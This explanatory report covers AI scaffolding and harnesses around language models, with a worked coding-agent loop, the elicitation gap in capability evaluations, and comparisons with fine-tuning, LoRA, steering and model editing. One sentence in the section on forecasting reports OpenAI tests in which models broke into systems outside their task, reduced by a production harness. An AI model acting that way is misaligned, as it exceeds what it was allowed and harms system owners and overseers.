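# AI scaffolding: making a trained model more capable without changing the model

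## Trained models and the programs built around them

AI scaffolding is the software that developers build around a trained AI model to make it more capable. The model is usually a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It takes text as input and returns text. The scaffold is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, carries out the commands in its output, and puts the results into the input of the next call. A model with a scaffold that lets it act in steps towards a goal is an agent. Coding products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are agents, and their makers usually call the scaffold a "harness".

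Scaffolding does not change the trained model. A developer can change a scaffold by editing some text or code and restarting the program, whereas changing the model takes more training. People can also keep building better scaffolds for a model long after its release, so a test for dangerous abilities that uses one scaffold may understate what the same model can do with another.

### What training fixes, and what happens in one call

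A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, denoted together by θ. During training, an algorithm runs the model on huge amounts of text, compares its predictions with how the text actually continues, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. Later rounds of training use worked examples or scores. When training ends, the developer stores the weights, and ordinary use of the model reads them without changing them.

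Models work on tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Willison, in *How coding agents work*, a guide for programmers, gives the phrase "the cat sat on the" as an example: a tokenizer turns it into six integers. Everything the model receives as input for one call is the context, written c. From c the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the step until the output is complete. If the output y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, its probability is the product of the steps:

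π_θ(y | c) = π_θ(y₁ | c) × π_θ(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × π_θ(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

One model call is then a single draw of y from π_θ(y | c). The letter π comes from reinforcement learning, where it denotes a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Some writers use "policy" for the behaviour of a whole agent. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) does so, and notes that this behaviour depends on prompts, tools and memory as well as weights. Here π_θ means the model alone.

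With θ fixed, a scaffold outside the model can change c, draw several outputs and choose among them, or do something with y and call the model again.

A model retains nothing from one call to the next. It seems to remember a conversation because the chat software sends the whole conversation again with every new message. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Using the Messages API*, tells them to do this, and adds that developers can write the earlier replies in the history themselves. The model has no record to check those replies against, so it processes invented history the same way as real history. Anthropic also has a test version of a service that keeps the conversation between requests for a few minutes at a time, storing it on Anthropic's servers, outside the model.

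The context has a maximum length, called the context window. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, explains that this limit covers a call's input and output tokens together.

### One repair, tried twice

Suppose a function in a small code repository applies a discount to a price, and a test of that function fails. The programmer types, "The discount test in my project fails. Please fix it."

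With a bare model, this is one call, and c contains only that sentence and none of the files on the programmer's computer. The probabilities in π_θ(y | c) are therefore spread over the many discount functions and mistakes that would fit the sentence. The output may be a request for the code, a list of common causes, or a guess at the whole function. The guess could be right, but nothing has run the test to check it, and the file doesn't change until the programmer copies the repair into it.

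Now put a short program around the same model. Its instructions tell the model how to write a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) and to write "exit" when the work is finished. The program looks like this:

```
c = instructions + task
while True:
    y = call_model(c)              # one draw from π_θ(y | c)
    c = c + y                      # keep what the model wrote
    command = extract_command(y)
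    if command == "exit":          # stopping rule
        break
    result = run(command)          # happens outside the model
    c = c + result                 # the next call receives the result
```

A run on the failing test might go as follows.

| Call | Command in the model's output | Result that the program adds to c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | run the tests | one failure in the discount test: expected 90, got 99.9 |
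| 2 | print the file `pricing.py` | the code, with the line `return price - percent / 100` |
| 3 | change that line to `return price - price * percent / 100` | a note that the command ran without output |
| 4 | run the tests | all tests pass |
| 5 | `exit` | none; the loop ends |

By the third call, the context contains the error message and the faulty line, so the model can easily write a correct repair, which was improbable in the bare call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes almost the same sequence, in which Claude Code runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them, and runs the tests again.

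θ is the same after the fifth call as before the first. The run changed one line in a file on the programmer's disk, and it built up a context that the program discards when it ends. If the programmer then put the original sentence to the bare model again, π_θ(y | c) would assign every possible answer exactly the probability it had before.

The pseudocode is close to working software. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, gives a loop of the same shape, and its first working agent takes only about 60 lines of code. The loop above stops when the model outputs "exit", while Codex stops when the model's output contains only a message to the user and no further command. Both programs treat the model's output as the signal that the work is done. The loop above does not check that the tests passed, so it would also have stopped if the model had output "exit"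 at the fourth call.

The comparison might be fairer if the programmer had pasted the file into the question. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *SWE-agent*, using GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, and 300 real problem reports from Python projects, known as SWE-bench Lite. When a keyword search put the files most relevant to each report into the context and the model wrote its repair in one go, it solved 2.67 per cent of the problems. The same model solved 11.00 per cent in a plain loop with a shell, and 18.00 per cent in a loop with commands designed for language models. Having files in the context did not make up for losing the chance to look around, try something and read the result, although a keyword search can also pick the wrong files. Among solved problems, the average cost was $0.13 for the single answer, $1.46 for the plain loop and $1.67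 for the loop with special commands. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain a single-answer method could have achieved by spending the same amount.

Those scores are now out of date, but the plain loop is still in use. The same group later released *mini-swe-agent*, which has a core of about 100 lines and gives the model a shell as its only tool. Its developers report scores above 74 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems checked by people. This set differs from the earlier one, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but with such a simple scaffold, the main explanation for a rise of that size is better weights. The SWE-bench team uses the program in a leaderboard that compares models by running them all with the same scaffold.

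### Where the loop comes from

The usual source for the basic loop is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". Its main experiments used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and kept those weights frozen. The researchers put one to six worked examples in the model's context, and it followed their pattern of writing a thought, writing an action, receiving an observation, and repeating. For factual questions, the model could search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. If aₜ is the action at step t and oₜ is the observation before it, the context at that step is cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), and the model draws the action from π(aₜ | cₜ). A thought adds to the context for later steps but has no effect on the outside world.

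The results were mixed. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, the loop scored 60.9 per cent, against 56.3 for a prompt that asked for written reasoning without searches. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia pages, the loop scored 27.4 per cent, against 29.4 for the reasoning-only prompt. Yao and colleagues read samples of the HotpotQA failures. Invented facts accounted for 56 per cent of the reasoning-only prompt's failures and none of the loop's. The loop's failures were more often due to faulty reasoning than the other prompt's were, and in some of them the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

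Researchers disagree about why the prompt worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested variations of it on tasks such as those in ALFWorld, a text game set in a household. It concluded that performance came from the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, not from mixing thoughts with actions, and that small changes such as synonyms disrupted it. This objection applies to the thoughts and the examples, but not to the simpler mechanism in the repair above, where the model could correct a line only if that line was in its context.

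Because the model has no memory between calls, each call has to process everything so far. If the first context has m tokens and every step adds k more, then n calls take in nm + kn(n − 1)/2 tokens, which grows with the square of n. Bolin acknowledges that the data Codex sends grows this way. Providers reduce the repeated work by storing and reusing the computation for the unchanged part of the context. When the context nears the limit of the window, Codex replaces it with a shorter version of the earlier steps. Scaffolds in everyday use add much more machinery, but most of it still changes c or what happens to y.

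### Changing the weights instead

Fine-tuning is further training that changes θ. An algorithm takes examples of good outputs, or scores for outputs the model has produced, and adjusts the weights to make the desired kind of output more probable. With the new weights θ′, π_θ′(y | c) differs from π_θ(y | c) for the same context c, with or without a scaffold. Some methods leave the original weights alone and train a small set of added ones. This also changes the model, because the added weights are part of θ′.

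Yao and colleagues also tried this, fine-tuning smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful runs of their loop. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned version with 8 billion weights did better in the loop than the version with 62 billion did with any of the prompts. What such training adds is still an open question. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes behaviour already within a model's reach more likely from training that extends that reach, and argues that learning from examples and learning from rewards can each do either.

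### The elicitation gap

Evaluators say that they "elicit" an ability when they get a model to display something it can already do. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's body for testing AI, lists the usual means: better prompts, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, an agent scaffold, and several copies of a model that criticise one another's work. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows a model doing and what it could do with better prompts, scaffolding or training. Write S(θ, s) for the score of weights θ in scaffold s, with the prompts counted as part of s. If a test reports S(θ, s₀), then

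elicitation gap = max S(θ′, s) − S(θ, s₀)

where the maximum runs over all the scaffolds s and modestly fine-tuned weights θ′ (θ itself included) that somebody could plausibly produce.

The effect of a scaffold on a model's score can be large. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) measured a score of about 33 per cent on SWE-bench Verified for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use that model had reached 62.2 per cent. The paper therefore made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. A score is also hard to interpret without a description of the scaffold. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, call such a score a claim about a testing configuration, and *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) warns that comparisons between models go wrong when each team uses its own best scaffold.

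The definition depends heavily on the word "plausibly", which METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to make more precise. In its guidelines, METR sorts an agent's failures by how easily someone could remove them. Spurious failures can be removed on any task with a small fix. For example, a bug in the scaffold may cut off the end of the task description, or the agent may submit its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused. METR advises evaluators to fix these failures or count the run as a success. For real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, it advises evaluators to make an honest effort to reduce them on practice tasks and let the remaining ones stand. Between these two groups are trade-offs, where a fix for one kind of task worsens performance on another. An agent that checks every step carefully, for example, may run out of budget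 before it finishes. METR described its guidelines as informed guesswork and had not tested whether failures fall into these groups.

Researchers can observe only the best result achieved so far, not the maximum in the formula. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) ran its tests in a single ReAct-type scaffold, so it presents its results as a conservative lower bound. The 62.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also a lower bound.

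## What counts as scaffolding

The elicitation gap depends on the best scaffold somebody could plausibly build, so its size depends on what counts as a scaffold. Most people would count the loop that repaired the discount function. It is less clear whether to count a well-worded question, or a program that asks a model the same question ten times and takes the most common answer.

The widest definition in common use comes from AISafety.info, a project that writes introductions to AI safety. It calls scaffolding a fuzzy term for "code built up around an LLM in order to augment its capabilities" (an LLM is a large language model). The project normally excludes code that alters the model's internals, such as fine-tuning or activation steering, which changes a model's intermediate values while it runs. In a note, it offers a second wording, in which a scaffold is any structure that calls a model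 as a subroutine, meaning as one step in a larger program. This wording includes a program that calls a model and merely blocks some of its answers, which the first leaves out because "augment" implies that the code is meant to make the model more capable.

Other introductions define scaffolding about as broadly. *What is AI scaffolding*, from the AI course provider BlueDot Impact, includes external tools, loops in which a model writes its own next prompt, and teams of models. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes any additional software around an AI system that helps it perform a task, and its simplest example is a calculator.

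### Where the words come from

AISafety.info explains "scaffolding" as a metaphor in which the model is a building and other structures are put up around it, but describes the origin of the term's use in AI as unclear. Its early example comes from *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which presents a visual editor that lets designers link model calls into a chain, so that the output of one call becomes the input of the next. In a music chatbot, for instance, one call decided whether a message was about music, and later steps reformatted text and queried YouTube. Four people tried the editor, and their chains averaged 5.5 steps.

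Most people would now call such a chain a scaffold. Wu and colleagues instead used the word for the help their editor gives its human users in understanding what the model can do, converting data between steps and tracking down errors. The paper is therefore weak evidence for where the modern meaning began.

The term "harness" is much older. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) traces it from an Old French word for armour and equipment to the straps that tie a draught animal to a cart, and then to the "test harness", the scripts programmers use to run code under controlled conditions. Machine-learning researchers then used "evaluation harness" for software that gives a model a set of tasks and scores it. That meaning is still in use, which causes confusion. The SWE-bench harness runs a finished agent to grade it, whereas an agent's own harness runs a model so that it can act.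 *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026, when the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto used it in passing and Trivedy, writing for the software company LangChain, then defined it. Trivedy also popularised the equation Agent = Model + Harness.

Some current uses of "scaffolding" mean something else. In *Scaffolding*, Osmani uses the word for the project templates, tests and documentation that a programmer puts in place before a coding agent starts work. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), scaffolds are hints that one model writes and inserts into another model's training prompts. Those hints affect what the second model learns and so change its weights, which the usual definitions rule out.

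### One enhancement among five

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses "scaffolding" much more narrowly. Scaffolding there is one of five kinds of "post-training enhancement", the paper's general term for a technique that improves a model after its initial training.

| Kind | What the developer does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
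| Tools | teaches the system to use something new | WebGPT, which OpenAI trained on records of people answering questions with a web browser |
| Prompting | changes the text of the input | worked examples; a request to reason step by step |
| Scaffolding | writes a program that structures the model's reasoning and passes information between copies of it | Tree of Thoughts, which searches through possible next steps; agents such as AutoGPT |
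| Solution choice | generates several answers and picks one | a trained checker that rates 100 solutions to a maths problem |
| Data | produces better material for fine-tuning | cleaned scientific text; explanations written by a larger model |

These categories do not separate methods that change the model's weights from methods that don't. Toolformer, one of the tool enhancements, learned to call a calculator and a search engine through fine-tuning, which took about 0.1 per cent as much computing as the original training. The survey's example of document retrieval also adds new weights to the model and trains them. A program that searches files and pastes the results into the context needs no training, but it would presumably also count as a tool enhancement.

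The kinds also overlap, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, because scaffolds often generate several candidate solutions. Tree of Thoughts has the model propose several next steps and rate them, so it could also count as solution choice, applied at every step instead of once at the end. An agent that searches the web belongs under both scaffolding and tools, so anyone adding up the gains from "scaffolding" under this scheme has to decide which category to count its gains in.

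### Two meanings of "post-training"

The word "post-training" can also be confusing. In AI laboratories it usually means fine-tuning a model with examples and rewards after pre-training, the first training on text. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it this way. One of its main cases is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a second model on people's preferences between answers, then use its scores to guide changes to the first model's weights.

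Davidson and colleagues' phrase "post-training enhancement" covers that stage and much more. If S(θ, s) is again the score of weights θ in scaffold s, post-training in the laboratory sense replaces θ with θ′. A post-training enhancement is any move from (θ, s) to (θ′, s′) that raises the score, including moves that leave the weights alone. The second International AI Safety Report also uses "post-training" broadly. In a passage quoted in *AI Safety*, on a blog by barnoldlaw (2026), its "post-training" techniques include letting models use more computing power. So if someone says recent progress came "from post-training", developers may or may not have changed the weights.

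*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do the laboratory kind of post-training themselves. The agent receives a model fresh from pre-training, a target benchmark and ten hours on one graphics processor, and has to train the model to score as well as possible. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in the Claude Code scaffold, trained a small Google model for a programming test. The scaffold enhanced Claude without changing its weights, and helped it post-train Google's model.

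The baseline has also changed. Davidson and colleagues counted InstructGPT, OpenAI's early method of training a model to follow instructions, as an enhancement. Developers now do this kind of training before they release a chat model, so it is already part of θ when others build a scaffold.

### Scaffold against harness

Many writers use "scaffold" and "harness" interchangeably. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), for example, has "scaffold" in its title and "harness" in its subtitle. Hugging Face's glossary separates them. It defines the scaffold as what the model works from: its instructions, the descriptions of its tools, the way software parses its replies, and what it remembers between steps. The harness runs the model by calling it, carrying out the actions it requests, and determining when to stop. The glossary also records a broader use of "harness" to mean everything except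 the model.

Scaffold and harness alternate within the ten-line repair program from the discount example. The opening instructions are scaffold, and the `while` loop is harness. The line that extracts a command from the model's output is scaffold, the line that runs the command is harness, and the line that adds the result to the context is scaffold. Hugging Face recommends the distinction mainly for training pipelines, where engineers need to reason about the two parts separately.

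Other authors divide the same software differently. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, Bui (2026) defines scaffolding as what assembles the agent before the first prompt, and the harness as what handles everything afterwards. By that definition, managing the context during a run belongs to the harness, although Hugging Face lists it under scaffolding. Barbaste and colleagues treat the words as near-synonyms, but when they do distinguish them, the scaffold is the structural code, including the loop, and the harness is the finished product around it. *PostTrainBench* also includes the loop in the scaffold.

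Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, drop the distinction between scaffold and harness and call the whole layer a harness, because software keeps reassembling the part supposedly built before the agent runs. Bui's own agent supports their argument. It builds its instructions and tool list at the start but rebuilds both when the set of available tools changes. The distinction may still help an engineer who explains which version of it they are using, but it fails as shared vocabulary because the same loop is called a scaffold in one paper and a harness in another.

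### Four conditions for a harness

De Macedo tries to settle the matter with a test. A system is an agent harness if, and only if, it meets four conditions while a task is under way:

- **Loop.** The system alternates between reasoning, action and observation, and what it observes can change the next step.
- **Tools.** The model can alter something outside itself, for example by editing files. Reading alone is not enough.
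- **Context management.** Something decides what enters and leaves the context according to its content. Cutting off old text when the window is full doesn't qualify.
- **Independent control.** At least one limit or check works whether or not the model cooperates, such as a cap on the number of tool calls.

The test does not require several agents, a user interface, a particular model or any fine-tuning. De Macedo applied it to six well-known coding systems, including Claude Code and Codex, and all six passed. De Macedo concedes that this proves little, because the systems were chosen as known harnesses. The exclusions are more informative. Autocomplete in a code editor fails because it suggests text without acting on the project. A pipeline that always retrieves, generates and formats fails because its results cannot change which step comes next.

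The context condition is the weak one. The repair program in the discount example fails it because the program adds every output and result to the context, whatever they contain. The program also has no independent control, since it stops whenever the model outputs "exit". Mini-swe-agent limits cost and steps, but according to Barbaste and colleagues it too keeps its whole history without selection. Applied strictly, the test therefore excludes mini-swe-agent, even though models solve most of SWE-bench Verified with it and Barbaste and colleagues, who borrow the core of de Macedo's definition, include it among their eleven harnesses.

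De Macedo does not apply the condition strictly either. The paper accepts as an "embryonic harness" a minimal loop that reruns a project's tests at every step and declares success only when they pass, although the loop as described does not select context. The argument for the condition is that results pile up over a long task and models do worse when useful information is diluted. This is a good reason to think context management makes a harness better, but it does little to show that a loop without it is not a harness. De Macedo elsewhere insists on keeping those two questions apart.

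### The definitions on eight cases

The columns below apply the definitions from AISafety.info, Davidson and colleagues, Hugging Face and de Macedo, in that order. Several entries are inferences, because none of the four sources discusses all eight cases.

| Case | Code around a model | One of five enhancements | Scaffold or harness | Four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single worded prompt | No: text, not code | No: prompting | Scaffold, if it is a standing instruction | No: no loop |
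| Worked examples in the prompt | Only if a program inserts them | No: prompting | Scaffold, if they are part of the standing instructions | No: no loop |
| Document retrieval before one call | Yes | No: tools | Scaffold, as part of the context | No: no loop, and it only reads |
| Majority voting | Yes | No: solution choice | Harness, in the broad use | No: no loop or tools |
| Fixed pipeline of model calls | Yes | Yes | Both | No: results cannot change the order |
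| Coding agent | Yes | Yes, though its tools may count separately | Both | Yes, if it selects context and has an independent control |
| Team of agents | Yes | Yes | Both, within each agent | Each agent may pass; a layer that only relays messages does not |
| Chat interface | Yes | Not listed | Harness, in the broad use | No: it takes no actions |

Only the coding agent fits all four definitions without much argument. The chat interface fits the wide definition, though less obviously, because it makes the model more capable by resending the earlier messages that a follow-up question depends on.

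Prompts are the most disputed case. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts system prompts, task prompts and worked examples as parts of a harness, which would make the first two rows both "yes". Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, define an agent as a system that wraps one or more model calls with outside interaction. They treat a single call as the limiting case, an agent allowed only one call and no actions. If so, there is no sharp line between prompting and scaffolding.

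Barbaste and colleagues report that Agentless, a program that always follows the same steps of locating a fault, writing a repair and validating it, did about as well as agent loops on SWE-bench Lite. De Macedo asks what controls a system while it acts, and for that purpose a fixed pipeline differs in kind from an agent loop. But there is no reason to exclude pipelines when measuring how many software faults a given model can repair.

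### Whether so wide a class helps with forecasting

The wide definition depends on where a developer makes a change, not on what the change does, so it covers every change to s in S(θ, s). A reworded instruction, a calculator and a thousand cooperating agents all count, though they have little in common except that none of them changes θ. Without the word "augment", the definition also covers software that makes an agent less capable. Gertler and colleagues count permission rules and sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach, as parts of a harness. They also cite preliminary OpenAI tests in which a production harness and system prompt reduced a model's propensity to break into systems outside its task by more than a hundredfold, compared with a research set-up.

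A broad definition of scaffolding is useful because forecasters often want to know what a model might do after its release, when most users can change the scaffold s but not the weights θ. Davidson and colleagues estimated that agents and the prompting methods they surveyed require no one-time computation. An estimate that covered only agent loops would miss improvements from voting, retrieval or better instructions, even though users would not care which category an improvement came from.

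This is a good argument for a wide boundary, but it doesn't show that "scaffolding" is one quantity with its own rate of growth. Davidson and colleagues estimate that step-by-step reasoning takes up to 10 times as much computing per answer as a direct reply, a tree-searching agent about 80 times as much on one programming test, and Tree of Thoughts about 100 times. A single trend would average over methods that differ this much in the computing they use, and probably in how much room they have left to improve. The survey measures enhancements by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the enhancement. It gives no such figure for many of the scaffolds, because the bare model could not do the task at all.

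Scaffolding also has no natural zero point, because every score comes from some prompt and some program that calls the model. "The gain from scaffolding" is therefore always a difference between two scaffolds, S(θ, s₁) − S(θ, s₀). Two forecasters who choose different baselines will report different gains from the same agent.

The techniques that count as scaffolding also change over time. Users once had to ask models to reason step by step, and developers now train models to do it unprompted. Under the heading "Post-training ate the harness", *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) proposes that something similar is happening with agents. Post-training here means the training a lab does after pretraining. The hypothesis is that training on coding-agent work replaces software that would otherwise choose what to try next, recover from failed steps and decide when a result is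 good enough. As evidence, the paper compares how models do in a plain chat with how the same models do in a simple coding-agent environment. Preview versions of DeepSeek V4 did about equally well in both. The final versions, which had comparable base models and much more coding-agent training, did clearly better in the agent environment. The paper calls this evidence suggestive, and it comes from one family of models. It also indicates that the training made a simple agent loop more useful, so training may replace the elaborate software built on top of the loop rather than the loop itself.

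A reasonable compromise is to keep the wide boundary and measure the parts separately. Gertler and colleagues split a harness into eight components: orchestration, context and memory, tools, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, verification, and the runtime, which handles tasks such as retries and time limits. They treat two components as separate when each can fail without the other. For example, permissions and sandboxing are separate because an agent may delete files it had no authority to delete while staying inside a sound sandbox. Their evidence comes from coding agents, and they describe the scheme's wider use as a hypothesis.

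*AI Harness Engineering* (2026) proposes a ladder for experiments, with the model, the task and the code repository held fixed. The lowest level is a minimal baseline. The next adds tools, the one after that adds project memory and a procedure for selecting context, and the top level adds observation and verification. The difference between neighbouring levels measures the effect of one named kind of support, which is much easier to interpret than the difference between two whole products. But the levels always come in the same order, so the ladder can't measure what verification would add to an agent that has tools but no project memory.

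## How scaffolding differs from fine-tuning and other changes inside the model

Definitions of scaffolding vary in breadth, but none includes changes to the model itself. Given the same context, the model computes the same probabilities with a scaffold as without one. Developers can also change a trained model's behaviour in several ways that do alter this computation.

This suggests testing doubtful cases by giving the model exactly the same tokens before and after a change and comparing the scores it computes for the next token. The change is outside the model if the scores match and inside it if they differ. This test is stricter than checking whether the trained weights θ changed, because activation steering changes the scores without changing θ.

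### What each method changes

A language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and uses vectors of 3,584 numbers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by matrices of weights. A matrix W turns an input vector x into h = Wx, sometimes plus a constant vector b, called a bias. W and b belong to θ. The vectors x and h are activations, the intermediate values that the computer calculates from the context during a call.

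| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Scaffolding | c becomes c′; the program may also draw several outputs y, choose among them or act on them |
| Full fine-tuning | θ becomes θ + Δθ, where Δθ can alter every weight |
| Low-rank adapter (LoRA) | a weight matrix W becomes W + BA |
| Activation steering | an activation h becomes h + αv |
| Model editing | a few chosen matrices W become W + ΔW, to alter something specific such as one fact |

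Full fine-tuning produces a complete second set of weights. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, that meant another 350 gigabytes for every task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed training a much smaller change. They left W as it was and trained two thin matrices, A with r rows and B with r columns, so that the layer computes

h = Wx + BAx

The adapter's rank, r, limits how complicated the change can be. For an example with r = 1, let W have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), let A be the single row (0.5, 0.25), and let B be the column (0.4, −0.2). For the input x = (1, 2), the original layer gives Wx = (2, 3). The adapter computes Ax = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1 and multiplies B by it, which gives (0.4, −0.2). Adding this to Wx gives the new output, h = (2.4, 2.8). The adapter's effect depends on the input. For (1, −2), Ax is 0, so the adapter changes nothing.

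An adapter saves no space for a matrix this small, but it saves a lot for a large one. A square matrix with 12,288 rows has about 151 million weights, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 24,576. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices of that size in GPT-3. When they used rank-4 adapters on two kinds of matrix, each new version of GPT-3 took 35 megabytes of storage instead of 350 gigabytes. In their tests, the adapted models did about as well as fully fine-tuned ones or better.

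In its simplest form, activation steering needs no trained matrices. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second recording from the first to get a steering vector v. When the model processes a user's prompt, the software adds αv to the activations at that layer, where α sets the strength. If the two recordings were (3, 1) and (1, 2), then v would be (2, −1). With α = 0.5, the software would add (1, −0.5) whatever the input, so the activation h = (2, 3) from the LoRA example would become (3, 2.5).

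With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, a model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Adding a vector for weddings to OpenAI's small GPT-2-XL, at the layer where it worked best, raised the share of outputs containing wedding-related words from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

*Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) compares the sizes of an adapter and a steering vector on Qwen2.5-7B. The rank-16 adapter covers four matrices in each layer. It has 16 × (d_in + d_out) numbers for a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, for a total of 360,448 per layer and 10,092,544 over the 28 layers. The steering vector has 3,584 numbers, one for each dimension of the activation at a single layer.

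Model editing goes back to the weights but aims at one target. Suppose that an internal vector k stands for the subject of a fact, and an editor wants the layer to return u for it instead of Wk. The smallest change that does this is

ΔW = (u − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

where kᵀ is k written as a row and ‖k‖² is the sum of its squared entries. In the example above, W sends k = (1, 2) to (2, 3). To make it return (4, 4) instead, ΔW needs the rows (0.4, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.4). Any vector at right angles to k passes through as before, but a vector that partly overlaps with k gets part of the change too. Practical editing methods are more elaborate than this, and Turner and colleagues warn of known side effects on a model's overall performance, as they do for fine-tuning.

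### Prompts that act like changes in the weights

Several recent papers blur these distinctions. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write fine-tuning of selected layers, LoRA and steering as one formula:

h = (W + m₁ΔW)x + (b + m₂Δb)

LoRA changes the first bracket, with ΔW = BA, and steering changes the second, with Δb = v. In layers that have a bias, a developer could therefore add αv to the bias once, save the result, and distribute the steered model as an ordinary file of weights. Whether steering "changes the weights" then depends on how the developer stores the vector, which is a good reason not to base the definition of scaffolding on it.

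The three methods also share a weakness. When Xu and colleagues increased the strength of each on Google's Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the models leaned further towards the intended concept, then levelled off, while their text became less coherent and relevant. They attribute this to strong interventions moving activations out of the region that the later layers learned to handle in training. They support this explanation by fitting curves to the results, so it remains a hypothesis.

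A harder challenge comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, who proved that a context can have the same effect as a change in weights. A standard layer first mixes information between tokens, in a step called attention, and then multiplies the result by a matrix W. Let a be the vector that attention passes on when some part of the context is missing, and a + δ the vector when that part is present. The layer gives the same output with the missing part restored as it would give without it under the altered matrix W + ΔW, where

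ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This is the same as the editing formula. If a = (1, 2) and the extra context changes it to (2, 2), then W gives (4, 4), which is what the edited matrix gave for (1, 2). Dherin and colleagues make this connection, citing earlier work that used explicit changes of this form to modify facts in a language model. They extend the proof to stacks of layers, where the context also produces a second term that resembles a steering vector.

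Prompting differs from fine-tuning even when a prompt is equivalent to an edit of the weights, because the equivalent edit depends on a and so is different for each token the layer processes and for each context. Fine-tuning applies one ΔW to every input from then on. Dherin and colleagues also point out that the computer never carries out the edit that corresponds to a prompt. W is the same in the next call. In the notation of this report, they show that changing c can have the same effect as changing θ for one input at a time, but the function π_θ stays the same. They also describe the series of edits that correspond to successive tokens as a kind of gradient descent, the procedure that trains models. They concede that any series of additions can be written that way, and they recover a recognisable training objective only for a simplified form of attention with specially chosen weights.

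In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treat prompts as a form of steering. They took a response that a model had written under an instruction to be sycophantic, computed the activations for that response with and without the instruction, and calculated the difference. The instruction changed the activations a lot at some tokens and very little at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token. Prompts and steering vectors both change activations, but with a prompt, the model's unchanged weights compute the change from the text.

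Fine-tuning and steering are not interchangeable either. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes of the two kinds have closely related effects, then gives a simple case where the effects differ. Suppose a layer takes a number x and returns x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning the weights after F gives x + aF(x). The paper's form of steering can depend on the activation, not just add a constant. Here it multiplies the whole output, giving s(x + F(x)). For x = 1 and x = −1, the original layer returns 2 and −1. Fine-tuning can turn these into 3 and −1, and steering can turn them into 4 and −2, but neither can do what the other does. In practice, though, the paper's trained steering came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, while training 0.04 per cent as many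 numbers.

### Access, cost and legibility

The practical differences matter more for most users than the algebra does.

| | Scaffold | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Steering | Model editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | a text interface | the weights, or a provider that trains on request | the weights, or such a provider | activations during the run | the weights |
| One-time cost | writing text and code | training every weight | training two thin matrices per chosen matrix | from two short model runs to a training run | a calculation or short training for each edit |
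| Cost per use | extra tokens and extra calls | none | none after merging BA into W | adding one vector at the chosen layer | none |
| How long it lasts | while the program runs | as long as the new weights are in use | as long as the adapter is in use | while the software adds the vector | as long as the new weights are in use |
| How to undo it | call the model without the program | reload the old weights | subtract BA or unload the adapter | stop adding the vector | reload the old weights or subtract ΔW |
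| Use with another model | the code usually runs, but the gain may differ | train again | train again | compute a new vector | edit again |
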